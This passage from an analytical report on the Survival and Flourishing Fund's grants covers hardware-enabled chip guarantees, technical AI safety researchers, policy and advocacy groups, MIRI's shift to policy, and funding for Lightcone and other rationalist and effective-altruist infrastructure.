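| 2023-H1 | $3,247,000 | $3,247,000 |
| 2024 | $204,000 | $204,000 |
| 2025 | $548,000 | $120,000 |
| 2026 Main Round | $2,201,000 | $775,000 |

METR's funding fell by 94% between its first two grants and then grew almost elevenfold in two years. It received nothing in the second half of 2023. In 2025, its unconditional funding equaled the Speculation Grant it already had, so all the money the round added depended on outside donations.

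METR's grants have probably varied more than its quality, because they also depend on how much money it already has and what else the evaluators could fund. An organisation that the evaluators rate highly can therefore receive a small grant. In 2025, METR had the largest entry in SFF's list of further funding opportunities, and all three panels recommended some money for it.

Palisade's funding has risen in every round since its first grant, from $370,000 in the second half of 2023 to $1,842,000 in 2026.

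### The 2024 hardware round

SFF devoted one round in 2024 to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that SFF asked applicants to read, argues for them on the grounds that governments can't effectively require safety measures unless they can be sure nobody is evading the rules. Training the most advanced AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which makes the chips a natural place to check compliance.

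The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) describes a device with two main parts. One is a secure processor that holds a set of rules and checks every instruction against them before the main AI processor can run it. The rules might cap the size of a training run, require a licence for computations above a certain size, or build a standard safety test into training. The parties to an agreement could jointly update the rules through a cryptographic procedure, without replacing the hardware.

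The second part protects the first from tampering. If sensors detected an attempt to open or bypass the device, they would disable the chip. A separate power source would keep this protection working offline. The rules would apply only to data-centre chips, not personal devices, and the chips would send out no data without their owner's permission.

Other proposals for controlling chips have a narrower purpose. The *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, another funder, gives the example of "offline licensing", in which a chip slows down unless a trusted verifier renews its licence. Another example is a mechanism that checks how many chips are connected to each other, which would help reveal a large training run. SFF wanted a device that could enforce many different rules because nobody yet knows which ones will be needed.

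SFF argued that the protection needn't be perfect, even if a government could break into any chip it physically possesses. If breaking into each chip takes expensive physical work and often destroys the chip, breaking into tens of thousands becomes unattractive even for a state. This argument assumes that attackers won't find a cheap method that works on every chip, and that large training runs will continue to need so many chips. SFF invited applicants both to build the design and to challenge its assumptions.

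SFF wanted documented prototypes within 12 months. It also wanted the technology to advance from level 2–4 to level 6–7 on the nine-point scale engineers use to rate maturity, roughly from an early concept to a working prototype tested under realistic conditions. SFF offered to pay more for faster work and by default required recipients to publish their designs and software openly. It dropped the usual requirement to request a Speculation Grant.

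#### The nine grants

Four Recommenders evaluated the applications, and two agreed to be named: Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists these grants, which add up to $4.1 million from Tallinn, FLI and Borgeson:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
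| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three companies, Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec, received 74% of the money, which fits the round's aim of getting prototypes quickly. Amodo builds specialised research equipment. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, says Amodo's hardware sped up a robotics project by 6–12 months. That project was separate from the flexHEG work, so the speedup is evidence of Amodo's engineering ability but not of progress on flexHEGs.

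Applicants had to specify delivery dates and conditions for success, but SFF's list describes every grant as general support. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the list whether the projects met their goals.

The Initiative Committee's $900,000 for flexHEG prototypes brought the year's total for this work to $5.0 million. The company Saturn Data received $500,000 of the committee's money.

### Hardware security since 2024

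SFF didn't repeat the hardware round, but it has continued to fund related work through its main rounds. The largest such grant in 2026 was $1,174,000 for Trustless TEE. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that runs programs without letting the machine's owner read or alter them. Existing versions require users to trust the manufacturer. Judging by its name, the project is meant to remove this requirement.

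TamperSec received $598,000 for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection". Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the system. Security Level 5 received $439,000. It shares its name with the highest level in a RAND framework for protecting weights from theft, and that level is intended to stop even the most capable states. Ulyssean, which makes verification and security tools, received $338,000, having already received $186,000 in 2025.

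These four grants total $2.5 million, about 9% of the technical money in 2026, whereas flexHEG work received 28% in 2024. The emphasis also seems to have widened from enforcing agreements to include preventing theft. TamperSec is the only company or university from the 2024 hardware round with later grants in SFF's table.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that Cankaya wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a verification system that rival countries could add to existing equipment instead of waiting for new chips. MIRI has received SFF grants, but there is no evidence that they paid for this paper.

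### Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies

The two largest technical recipients of 2026 were Oath Technologies ($2,975,000) and Atlas Computing ($2,776,000). Atlas began in October 2023 as a non-profit with two staff, Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham. It planned to build prototypes related to Safeguarded AI, an ARIA research programme. Atlas reported early on that it had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from SFF and the company Protocol Labs. SFF's table has no row for Atlas before 2026, so SFF's share of this money was probably a Speculation Grant or a Lightspeed grant that the table omits.

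Much of Atlas's early work was on formal verification, which means writing an exact description of what a program should do, called a specification, and proving mathematically that the program meets it. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, argues that software developers should use the method more widely as AI writes more code. Few people have the necessary skills, but he expects AI to help with this too.

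A program can be proved to meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is faulty, so Atlas works on tools for writing and checking specifications. *Evan Miyazono*, published by Schmidt Sciences, describes one such AI tool that Atlas is to develop under the funder's programme on trustworthy AI. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) also reported a grant for prototypes of such tools, starting with descriptions of cryptography.

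In mid-2025, Atlas Computing announced that Miyazono had become a research fellow at Convergent Research. He thought formal verification and hardware governance were both better suited to the scale of a focused research organisation, and he planned to do much of this work through Convergent. According to Convergent Research's *About us*, such organisations build research infrastructure that universities, companies and governments would not otherwise provide. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, similarly recommends a publicly backed research programme for chips, possibly in the form of a focused research organisation.

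By February 2026, Atlas itself had turned to the broader task of recruiting people to identify neglected problems in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, design a solution to each and find a team to carry it out. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2026) wrote that he was showing funders a draft proposal and budget. The new task makes Atlas partly an incubator, so it is debatable whether it belongs among technical research groups.

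The same update covers CSLib, a project to express undergraduate computer science in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Atlas researcher Alexandre Rademaker, the project's technical lead, had launched its website and begun formalising an Amazon library for calculations with very large numbers. This work came before SFF's 2026 round, so the $2.8 million can't have paid for it.

The 2026 grant may not be for Atlas's new strategy. Atlas became an independent charity in 2025, but SFF lists Convergent as the recipient. The grant could support Miyazono's verification or hardware work at Convergent, or the listing could just be an administrative arrangement.

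It is less clear what Oath Technologies does. SFF's table lists its grant, also made through Convergent, only as general support. Oath might be a new focused research organisation, and Miyazono's plans make verification or hardware governance a plausible subject, but this is a guess. The lack of detail matters more because Oath alone accounts for a tenth of SFF's technical funding in 2026.

### Individual theorists

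SFF also supports individuals and very small groups working on the theory of AI alignment. Many of them study "agent foundations", the mathematics of how a system could represent the world, reason about itself and pursue goals. Their work needs little computing power, so a grant of about $200,000 can support a researcher for a year or more.

John Wentworth, who studies how minds divide the world into concepts, received $258,000 in 2025, and his collaborator David Lorell received $230,000. Neither is listed under his own name for 2026. James Payor received $202,000 in 2025 and $207,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant was for research on the foundations of formal verification.

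Speculation Grants are especially important for these researchers because someone living on grants can't easily wait for a full round to finish. The grants supplied $200,000 of Wentworth's recommendation and $130,000 of Lorell's. Payor's Speculation Grant was $210,000, slightly more than the amount eventually recommended in the round.

A programme led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat received $103,000 in 2024, $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026. In 2025 the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the simulated evaluator each recommended at least $147,000 for it.

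These theorists and two similar groups, the Agent Foundations Field Network and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, received about $1.7 million in 2025, a sixth of SFF's technical funding. Comparable grants came to $1.9 million in 2026, but made up only about 7% of technical funding that year. Over half of the $1.9 million went to Dovetail, another agent foundations group, and $1,000,000 of Dovetail's $1,019,000 came from Moskovitz.

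SFF has made a few grants to researchers who doubt that anyone can make advanced AI safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that humans may be unable to control advanced AI, received $274,000 for his group in the first half of 2023. A project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs received $170,000 in the previous round, and one called AGI Inherent Non-Safety received $135,000 in 2024.

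### Training new researchers

MATS, formerly the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. SFF lists $1.4 million in grants to it between 2023 and 2025, including $97,000 for its London branch. That total understates its funding because the 2023 row doesn't fully reflect its earlier Speculation Grant. MATS has no grant in the 2026 Main Round.

AI Safety Camp, which organises beginners into research teams, has received $585,000 since 2021. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. It has received $1.8 million, but most of this depended on matching donations, including $482,000 of its $564,000 in 2026.

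These training programmes relied on different panels of evaluators in 2025. The Main Track panel recommended all of MATS's $289,000, while the Freedom Track panel recommended all of AI Safety Camp's $200,000 and nearly all of PIBBSS's money. Changing the members of one panel could therefore greatly affect a programme's funding.

Some of the largest 2026 grants for training and local research communities went to the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which received $970,000, up from $336,000 a year earlier, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which received $496,000. The Singapore grant is part of a wider geographical spread than in SFF's early years, when nearly all of its technical grants went to groups in California.

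## Which policy and advocacy groups have been funded?

SFF has listed about $63 million for policy and advocacy, more than half of it in 2025 and 2026. The total for 2019 and 2020 was only about $0.5 million, most of which went to The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit ($197,000), and AI Impacts ($130,000). By 2025 policy was the largest class, at $18.0 million, and thirteen policy groups received at least $500,000 each.

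The Future Society and AI Impacts still receive grants and have each received about $1.6 million in total, but nine groups that first appeared in SFF's table in 2021 or later have each received more than $2 million. Together, those nine account for almost half of the policy money. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include Matching Pledges.

| Recipient | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
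|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2.81 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 6.4 |
| AI Futures Project | – | – | 0.51 | 2.04 | 1.31 | 3.8 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | 0.42 | 2.62 | 0.77 | – | 3.8 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.60 | 2.8 |
| Effective Institutions Project | – | – | 0.21 | 0.38 | 2.19 | 2.8 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0.86 | 0.12 | – | 0.76 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
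| Foundation for American Innovation | – | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 2.5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | – | – | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | – | 0.44 | 1.64 | – | 2.1 |

### Research and advice for governments

SFF's first large policy grants went mostly to British groups. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks, received $1.9 million in 2021, half of SFF's policy funding that year. Another $861,000 went to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and $171,000 to a parliamentary group on future generations.

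The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has received at least $565,000 every year since. In 2024 and 2025, the Main Track supplied 95% of its money. Of its $1,082,000 grant in 2026, $650,000 depends on outside donations.

GovAI's funding has been more erratic, with no listed grants in 2022 or 2024. None of its $756,000 in 2025 came from the Main Track. Most came from the simulated average of all the Recommenders ($431,000) and the Fairness Track ($318,000). Only $60,000 was unconditional. GovAI had chosen a matching rate of 0.25x, so it needed to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to claim the rest.

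The Oxford China Policy Lab and the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions, together received a fifth of the policy money in 2026. The lab had started with a grant of $10,000 in 2022.

Several other groups in this field have received more than $1 million:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has received $1.6 million, including $402,000 from when it was a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.
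- The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the United Nations in Geneva, has received $1.4 million.
- The Safe AI Forum has received $1.1 million, including $500,000 for its International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists.
- RAND's technology and security centre received $1.0 million in 2025, almost half of it in advance as a Speculation Grant.

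SFF has also supported smaller national groups, such as Good Ancestors Policy in Australia ($703,000) and the Norwegian think tank Langsikt ($524,000).

### Lobbying and campaigns

American tax law affects how these groups organise themselves. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction but may do only a limited amount of lobbying. An organisation under section 501(c)(4) can make lobbying its main activity, but its donors usually get no deduction. The lobbying limit affects even groups that mostly publish and persuade, such as MIRI. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote, in a discussion under a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, that its 501(c)(3) status limits its work in Washington.

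Some charities set up a separate organisation for political work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has its Action Fund, which SFF's table lists under its own legal name. The Action Fund's first row, from 2023, has "N/A" as the receiving charity, as do the rows for two companies in the same round. This may mean Tallinn paid the money directly or through SFC rather than through a donor-advised fund.

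The Action Fund also received $1,120,000 of the $1,621,000 that the main round of 2024 recommended for it in advance, as a Speculation Grant. That was more than a quarter of all the recommended money that SFF had paid in advance in that round. Lobbyists have reason to want money quickly, since a bill can pass or fail within the six to eight months that a round takes, but SFF doesn't explain this grant.

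Funding for the AI Policy Institute rose from $442,000 in 2024 to $1,635,000 in 2025. Funding for Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement, rose from $50,000 to $516,000 over the same period. Nearly all of Encode's 2025 money came from the Freedom Track, while the AI Policy Institute received $958,000 from the Main Track and $584,000 from the Freedom Track.

None of these three groups is listed in the 2026 Main Round, although they received $2.9 million between them in 2025. They may not have applied, or the evaluators may have preferred others. The Action Fund's absence is the most surprising because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of further opportunities showed $840,000 for it if an extra $15 million were available, the third-largest amount on the list. The AI Policy Institute doesn't appear to be on that list, which suggests that the Recommenders saw less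 use for money beyond the $1.6 million it already had.

The main campaigning group SFF funded in 2026 is PauseAI Global, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. It received $1,497,000, and its German branch received $38,000. Neither had appeared in SFF's table before. None of this money depends on matching, so the evaluators gave a protest movement more certain funding than they gave GovAI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

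### Forecasting, journalism and film

SFF's grants to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are easier to understand as support for public communication than as support for forecasting. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, describes in detail how AI could overtake human abilities within a few years. The group published it in April 2025, between SFF's 2024 and 2025 recommendations.

Its funding quadrupled between those rounds, and its support came from a different panel. In 2024 the Freedom Track supplied $352,000 of its $505,000. In 2025 the Main Track alone recommended $1,530,000. The attention that *AI 2027* received is a plausible reason, but the Main Track also had new members in 2025, who may have valued forecasting more.

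The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains and funds reporters who cover AI. It had unusually broad support in 2025, when all three panels recommended money for it and just over half of its $783,000 came from the simulated average. The Civic AI Security Program, which builds demonstrations of AI's capabilities to show the public and policymakers the risks, has received $850,000.

HitRecord, the media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, received $1.2 million in two grants from the Initiative Committee in 2024. The money went to HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC, so it was presumably meant for films or other media about AI safety, though SFF's table lists both grants only as general support. HitRecord received more than twice as much as Tarbell that year.

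SFC, which pays the committee's grants, may consult other organisations first. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the organisations' opinions aren't binding. SFC had earlier told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel could veto grants. Ashkie attributed this to confusion within the company. SFC usually tells Speculators and Recommenders how many organisations supported or opposed a grant, but not which ones. Whether the panel considered HitRecord is not public.

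### Law and whistleblowing

Legal groups received very little until 2026. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, received $483,000 between 2021 and 2023. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Legal Safety Lab first appeared in the table in 2024, when the lab's $29,000 went through LASST. The lab has since become a Dutch foundation and is listed as a receiving charity itself.

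The two groups received a combined $251,000 in 2025 and $1.78 million in 2026, about a tenth of that year's policy money. Moskovitz contributed $553,000 to LASST, but Tallinn's contribution to the two groups also grew almost fivefold. The evaluators may have become more interested in legal work because lawyers can act under existing laws instead of waiting for new ones, though nothing in SFF's announcements confirms this.

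SFF has also begun to fund outside monitoring of AI companies and support for whistleblowers. OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers at AI companies, received $251,000 in 2025 through a German whistleblowing charity. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, received $371,000 the same year. Psst.org, which helps people in technology companies disclose information safely, received $294,000 in 2026 and is the only one of the three with a grant in the latest round.

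### Left and right

The policy recipients include groups with very different politics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, has received more money in every round since its first grant in 2023. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that mostly studies marriage and family life, received $295,000 from Tallinn in 2026. The Center for Humane Technology, best known for its criticism of social media companies, received $468,000 in 2025.

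The Main Track was the largest supporter of both the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of social media, in 2025, with $402,000 for the first and $344,000 for the second. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for either group.

The Fairness Track supported university laboratories that SFF would probably not have funded otherwise. In 2024 it supplied all the money for Emma Pierson's research at Berkeley ($365,000), Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000) and a University of Rhode Island laboratory that studies machine learning in social settings ($163,000). Of these, only Brown's clearly belongs in the policy category. In 2025 the track also supplied all the money for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell ($170,000).

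None of the three laboratories from the 2024 round had a Speculation Grant, which applicants normally need to be evaluated, so a Recommender had probably admitted them directly. Only nine of that round's 80 recipients lacked one, and eight of those nine received most or all of their money from the Fairness Track. The panel therefore seems to have looked for applicants outside SFF's usual circles, instead of choosing differently among the same applicants.

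The recipients vary in their politics, but the money isn't evenly spread among them. The Foundation for American Innovation has received more than the Center for Humane Technology and these four laboratories combined, though its grants make up only about 4% of all policy funding. Most policy funding goes to groups without an obvious party leaning.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that moved from technical research to policy while SFF was funding it. It focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had grown more doubtful about technical research and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the development of frontier AI for long enough to find another way forward.

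A reader commenting on MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach, since these need different skills. By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a separate governance team, and it was looking for people with policy experience. It still supported a small amount of technical research.

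SFF's funding didn't follow the new strategy immediately. MIRI received only $54,000 in 2024, all from the Freedom Track. It may not have needed more. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had just over two years of reserves and had dropped its plan for a fundraiser.

A year later, MIRI expected to finish the year with $10 million, short of its $16 million target, which would cover two years of planned spending (MIRI, 2025). SFF recommended $1,607,000, which MIRI would receive only if other donors gave as much by 31 December.

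The Main Track's share was only $46,000, perhaps partly because two of its six panel members, Bourgon and Soares, were from MIRI. Recommenders can't fund an organisation with which they have a conflict of interest, so at most four members could have supported MIRI.

MIRI raised enough to claim the whole pledge. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, and matching brought the total to $3,409,437. The difference is exactly the $1,607,000 pledged, so the Speculation Grant included in the pledge was evidently conditional on matching too.

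The pledge probably brought in some money that MIRI would not otherwise have raised, though how much is unclear. Donors had given only $515,000 before 25 December. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, $582,000 of it on the final day, and MIRI's first count was just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match. MIRI says many donors rallied to close the gap, but a late rush is common in American fundraising because 31 December is also the deadline for that year's tax deductions.

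MIRI's account of its work in 2025 is mostly about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI also reports that members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. This is weak evidence of an effect on policy, because MIRI doesn't name the members and made the claim in an appeal for donations.

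MIRI met the conditions of SFF's pledge only at the very end of the year, so the money can't have paid for any of this and instead went towards plans for 2026. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million that year, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which is now mostly governance work. Outreach would rely less on new material and more on helping other people warn their own audiences about superintelligence.

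Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million, together eight times SFF's pledge. MIRI says its reserves have roughly tripled. MIRI received no general grant in SFF's 2026 Main Round, where even a strong supporter among the Recommenders would have struggled to argue that it needed one. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI equals about a third of what he gave to all 70 organisations he supported through SFF that year.

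## How much has gone to rationalist and effective-altruist infrastructure?

SFF has listed about $29 million for the infrastructure of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, including websites and funds that pass on donations. About 45% went to LessWrong and the organisation that now runs it, Lightcone Infrastructure. Rationalists here are people around LessWrong who study how to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

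The amounts below are in millions of dollars. They leave out $200,000 that Lightcone received for flexHEG prototypes.

| Year | LessWrong and Lightcone | All infrastructure | Lightcone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 2021 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 27% |
| 2023 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 44% |
| 2024 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 2025 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 2026 Main Round | 3.7 | 4.9 | 75% |

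Without Lightcone, funding for infrastructure fell from $4.4 million in 2021 to about $1.2 million in 2026.

### LessWrong and Lightcone

LessWrong's first grant in the table is $260,000 from the third quarter of 2019, two years after a small team relaunched the forum. The team later took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and is listed under that name from the second half of 2021. It has received $13.0 million in total, more than any other recipient on SFF's list.

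Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. It paid $16.5 million for the hotel that became Lighthaven and about $6 million to renovate it, according to its late-2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

From 2020 to early 2023, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year, not counting the construction of Lighthaven. SFF's grants to Lightcone for 2020 to 2022 averaged $1.1 million a year, so they could have covered about half of this spending. They were a much smaller part of the full budget, which was $8 million a year before Lightcone cut it to $3 million in 2023.

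The cut came after Lightcone lost two of its three main funders. One was the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees.

The other was Open Philanthropy. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects. In a fundraising post, Lightcone says that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, then refused to accept further recommendations to fund it, for reasons of reputation rather than cost-effectiveness. Moskovitz nevertheless supplied $3.0 million of Lightcone's SFF grant in 2026, so any objection he had was apparently not permanent.

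#### The FTX settlement

Tallinn and SFC provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. Most of this was an advance on later donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what future rounds recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

This money is probably the $1.72 million that the Initiative Committee granted Lightcone in 2024, since the amount and year fit and SFC pays the committee's grants. If so, the committee was helping Lightcone out of a legal dispute, and the grant is poor evidence that it thought the S-Process had given Lightcone too little.

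It would also mean that SFF's table counts some money twice, first as the advance and then as recommendations that Tallinn pays only in part. The 2025 row for Lightcone includes $650,000 in conditional money, equal to a match of 25 cents per dollar on $2.6 million of donations. Lightcone told donors to expect only 12.5 cents per dollar, or $325,000 at most. If Lightcone claims all its matching money, the $13.0 million in the table will correspond to about $11.7 million in actual payments once Tallinn has recovered the whole advance.

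The same correction applies to the share of Lightcone's budget that SFF meets. SFF's main 2024 round recommended $513,500, about a sixth of the $3 million Lightcone needed for 2025. The 2025 recommendation was $1.31 million, but half of that, $656,000, is about a third of the $2 million Lightcone sought for 2026 in *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Other donors had given $1.46 million through that appeal by June 2026.

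The 2026 recommendation is nearly twice the $2 million. Even if Tallinn withholds half of his part, Lightcone would receive about $3.3 million, provided it raises enough to claim the matching money. SFF's support has grown from a fraction of Lightcone's annual needs to more than a year's worth.

Lighthaven makes those needs harder to predict. In 2024 the campus earned about $1.8 million from events and cost $2.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Lightcone Infrastructure expected it to break even in 2025, but it still needed roughly $400,000 in donations that year. LessWrong has almost no income of its own. Lightcone estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost over $1 million.

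#### Lightcone's part in SFF's own process

Lightcone, the largest recipient of SFF's money, helped build the software for the S-Process, the system that allocates it. Lightcone also ran Lightspeed Grants. Its announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, says that members of SFF's Speculation Grants programme could spend their existing budgets on urgent applications there. Lightcone says it did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed.

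About half of all Recommenders have had to abstain from recommending money for Lightcone Infrastructure, usually because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone complains that this reduces its funding, which is plausible. But the recusals also mean that its lead over every other recipient depends on the judgment of relatively few people, in a community where most potential judges know the applicant.

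### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which became known for workshops on reasoning and decision-making, received the largest grant of the first half of 2021, $1,207,000. Its next grant, in the second half of 2022, was $450,000. The table then lists no more grants to CFAR until 2026, when SFF recommended $5,000. Its total is $2.2 million, one sixth of Lightcone's.

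Personal ties evidently did not protect CFAR. Andrew Critch, who established SFF, also co-founded CFAR, and Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, volunteered there.

A 2020 Open Philanthropy survey suggests that funders may have seen LessWrong as better value. Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it thought was good what had helped them, and weighted their answers by how much impact it expected each person to have. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. The survey covered only people whom one funder already valued, so it may reflect how they entered the field more than who improved their reasoning. SFF made its largest grant to CFAR in 2021, so the result can't have been decisive.

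The table lists CFAR as the receiving charity for $10.3 million, of which just over a fifth was for its own work. The rest was for LessWrong and Lightcone, which CFAR sponsored until 2024, and for smaller projects such as rationality meetups ($140,000).

Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes the separation, in which a new charity would take over many of the staff. The 2024 rows show the change in progress. The main round's grant went to Lightcone's own charity, and the Initiative Committee's grant went through CFAR.

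### Funds that pass money on

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective-altruism movement, has received $2.8 million from SFF over three rounds: $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021, and $692,000 in the second half of 2023. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement itself, received $699,000 in 2021. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, received $1.4 million between 2022 and 2024.

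Such grants have no single cause, because the fund's managers choose the final recipients later. The Long-Term Future Fund's reports from 2021 show how varied the choices were. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants worth $1.65 million. They include:

- $250,000 for a doctorate on AI safety
- $135,000 for the Legal Priorities Project
- $100,000 for an app to fight pandemics
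- $80,000 for a method of investigating subjects that lack an established theory

*July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists another 18 grants worth $982,469. About a fifth of the money paid for a forecasting tournament on existential risks, in which experts and experienced forecasters would try to persuade each other. Another 18% helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation. Just under half went to technical AI safety research and to people training for it. The rest included funding for a book on the history of longtermist thought and a study of how long the effects of ballot initiatives last.

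Dividing SFF's money among causes in the same proportions would be arbitrary, because the fund had other donors and its reports don't match individual donations to individual grants. It would also miss some recipients after July 2021, because the fund made public reports optional for them.

According to the reports, the fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, hoped to spend $3–8 million in 2021, and applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million. SFF's $675,000 was 45–68% of that request. The second grant brought the fund's total from SFF that year to $2.1 million, more than a quarter of its budget even if it had spent the full $8 million.

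Regranting also gives some organisations two routes to the same donor's money. GovAI, the Legal Priorities Project and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative all received grants from both SFF and the fund in 2021. In one case the two funders coordinated. The fund gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, on the understanding that the first $120,000 of any SFF award to him would go back to the fund. SFF then recommended $1,000,000 for Krueger. The table doesn't show whether that figure includes the $120,000. If the figure does include it, more than a tenth of what looks like a grant for technical research became available for other causes.

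Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, was one of the fund's managers at the time. He has said that Lightcone never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund because of this conflict of interest.

### Forecasting, careers and housing

SFF has given about $3.5 million to four organisations that make forecasting tools. Nearly half went to Manifold Markets, a site where users bet play money on future events. Manifold received $343,000 in the first half of 2022 and $1,241,000 a year later. Manifold is a company, and SFF's money reached it through two charities, first Rethink Charity and then Manifold for Charity. Manifold for Charity also received $90,000 in 2024 for Manifund, its grantmaking platform.

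Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts instead of running a market, received its only listed grant, $750,000, in 2025. Its chief executive, Deger Turan, was a Recommender in 2024 but was not among those SFF named for 2025. The other two recipients are the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute ($723,000 since 2020), which develops software for estimating uncertain quantities, and Sage Future ($468,000 in 2025 and 2026).

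80,000 Hours received $280,000 in SFF's first round, more than any other recipient and nearly a third of the round's money. It has received only $432,000 since then, almost half of it from the Initiative Committee in 2024. Given the results of Open Philanthropy's survey, the low later total probably reflects the organisation's other income more than doubts about its work. 80,000 Hours spent about $6 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, and SFF listed only $180,000 for it in those three years.

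Grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism have been similarly modest. In the second half of 2023, SFF made separate grants to its online, events and community health teams, totalling $405,000. The centre received $117,000 in 2025 and $12,000 in 2026. SFF also gave $76,000 in 2023 for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that hosted effective-altruist events. This was much less than it gave the owner of Lighthaven.

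The main exception to the decline is the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, which provides cheap or free housing to people studying or working on effective-altruist projects. It received $82,000 in 2021, $224,000 in 2022 and $885,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant, of which $239,000 depends on matching donations, was the second-largest infrastructure grant in that round. CEEALAR and Lightcone together received 93% of that year's infrastructure money.

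### The general existential-risk institutes

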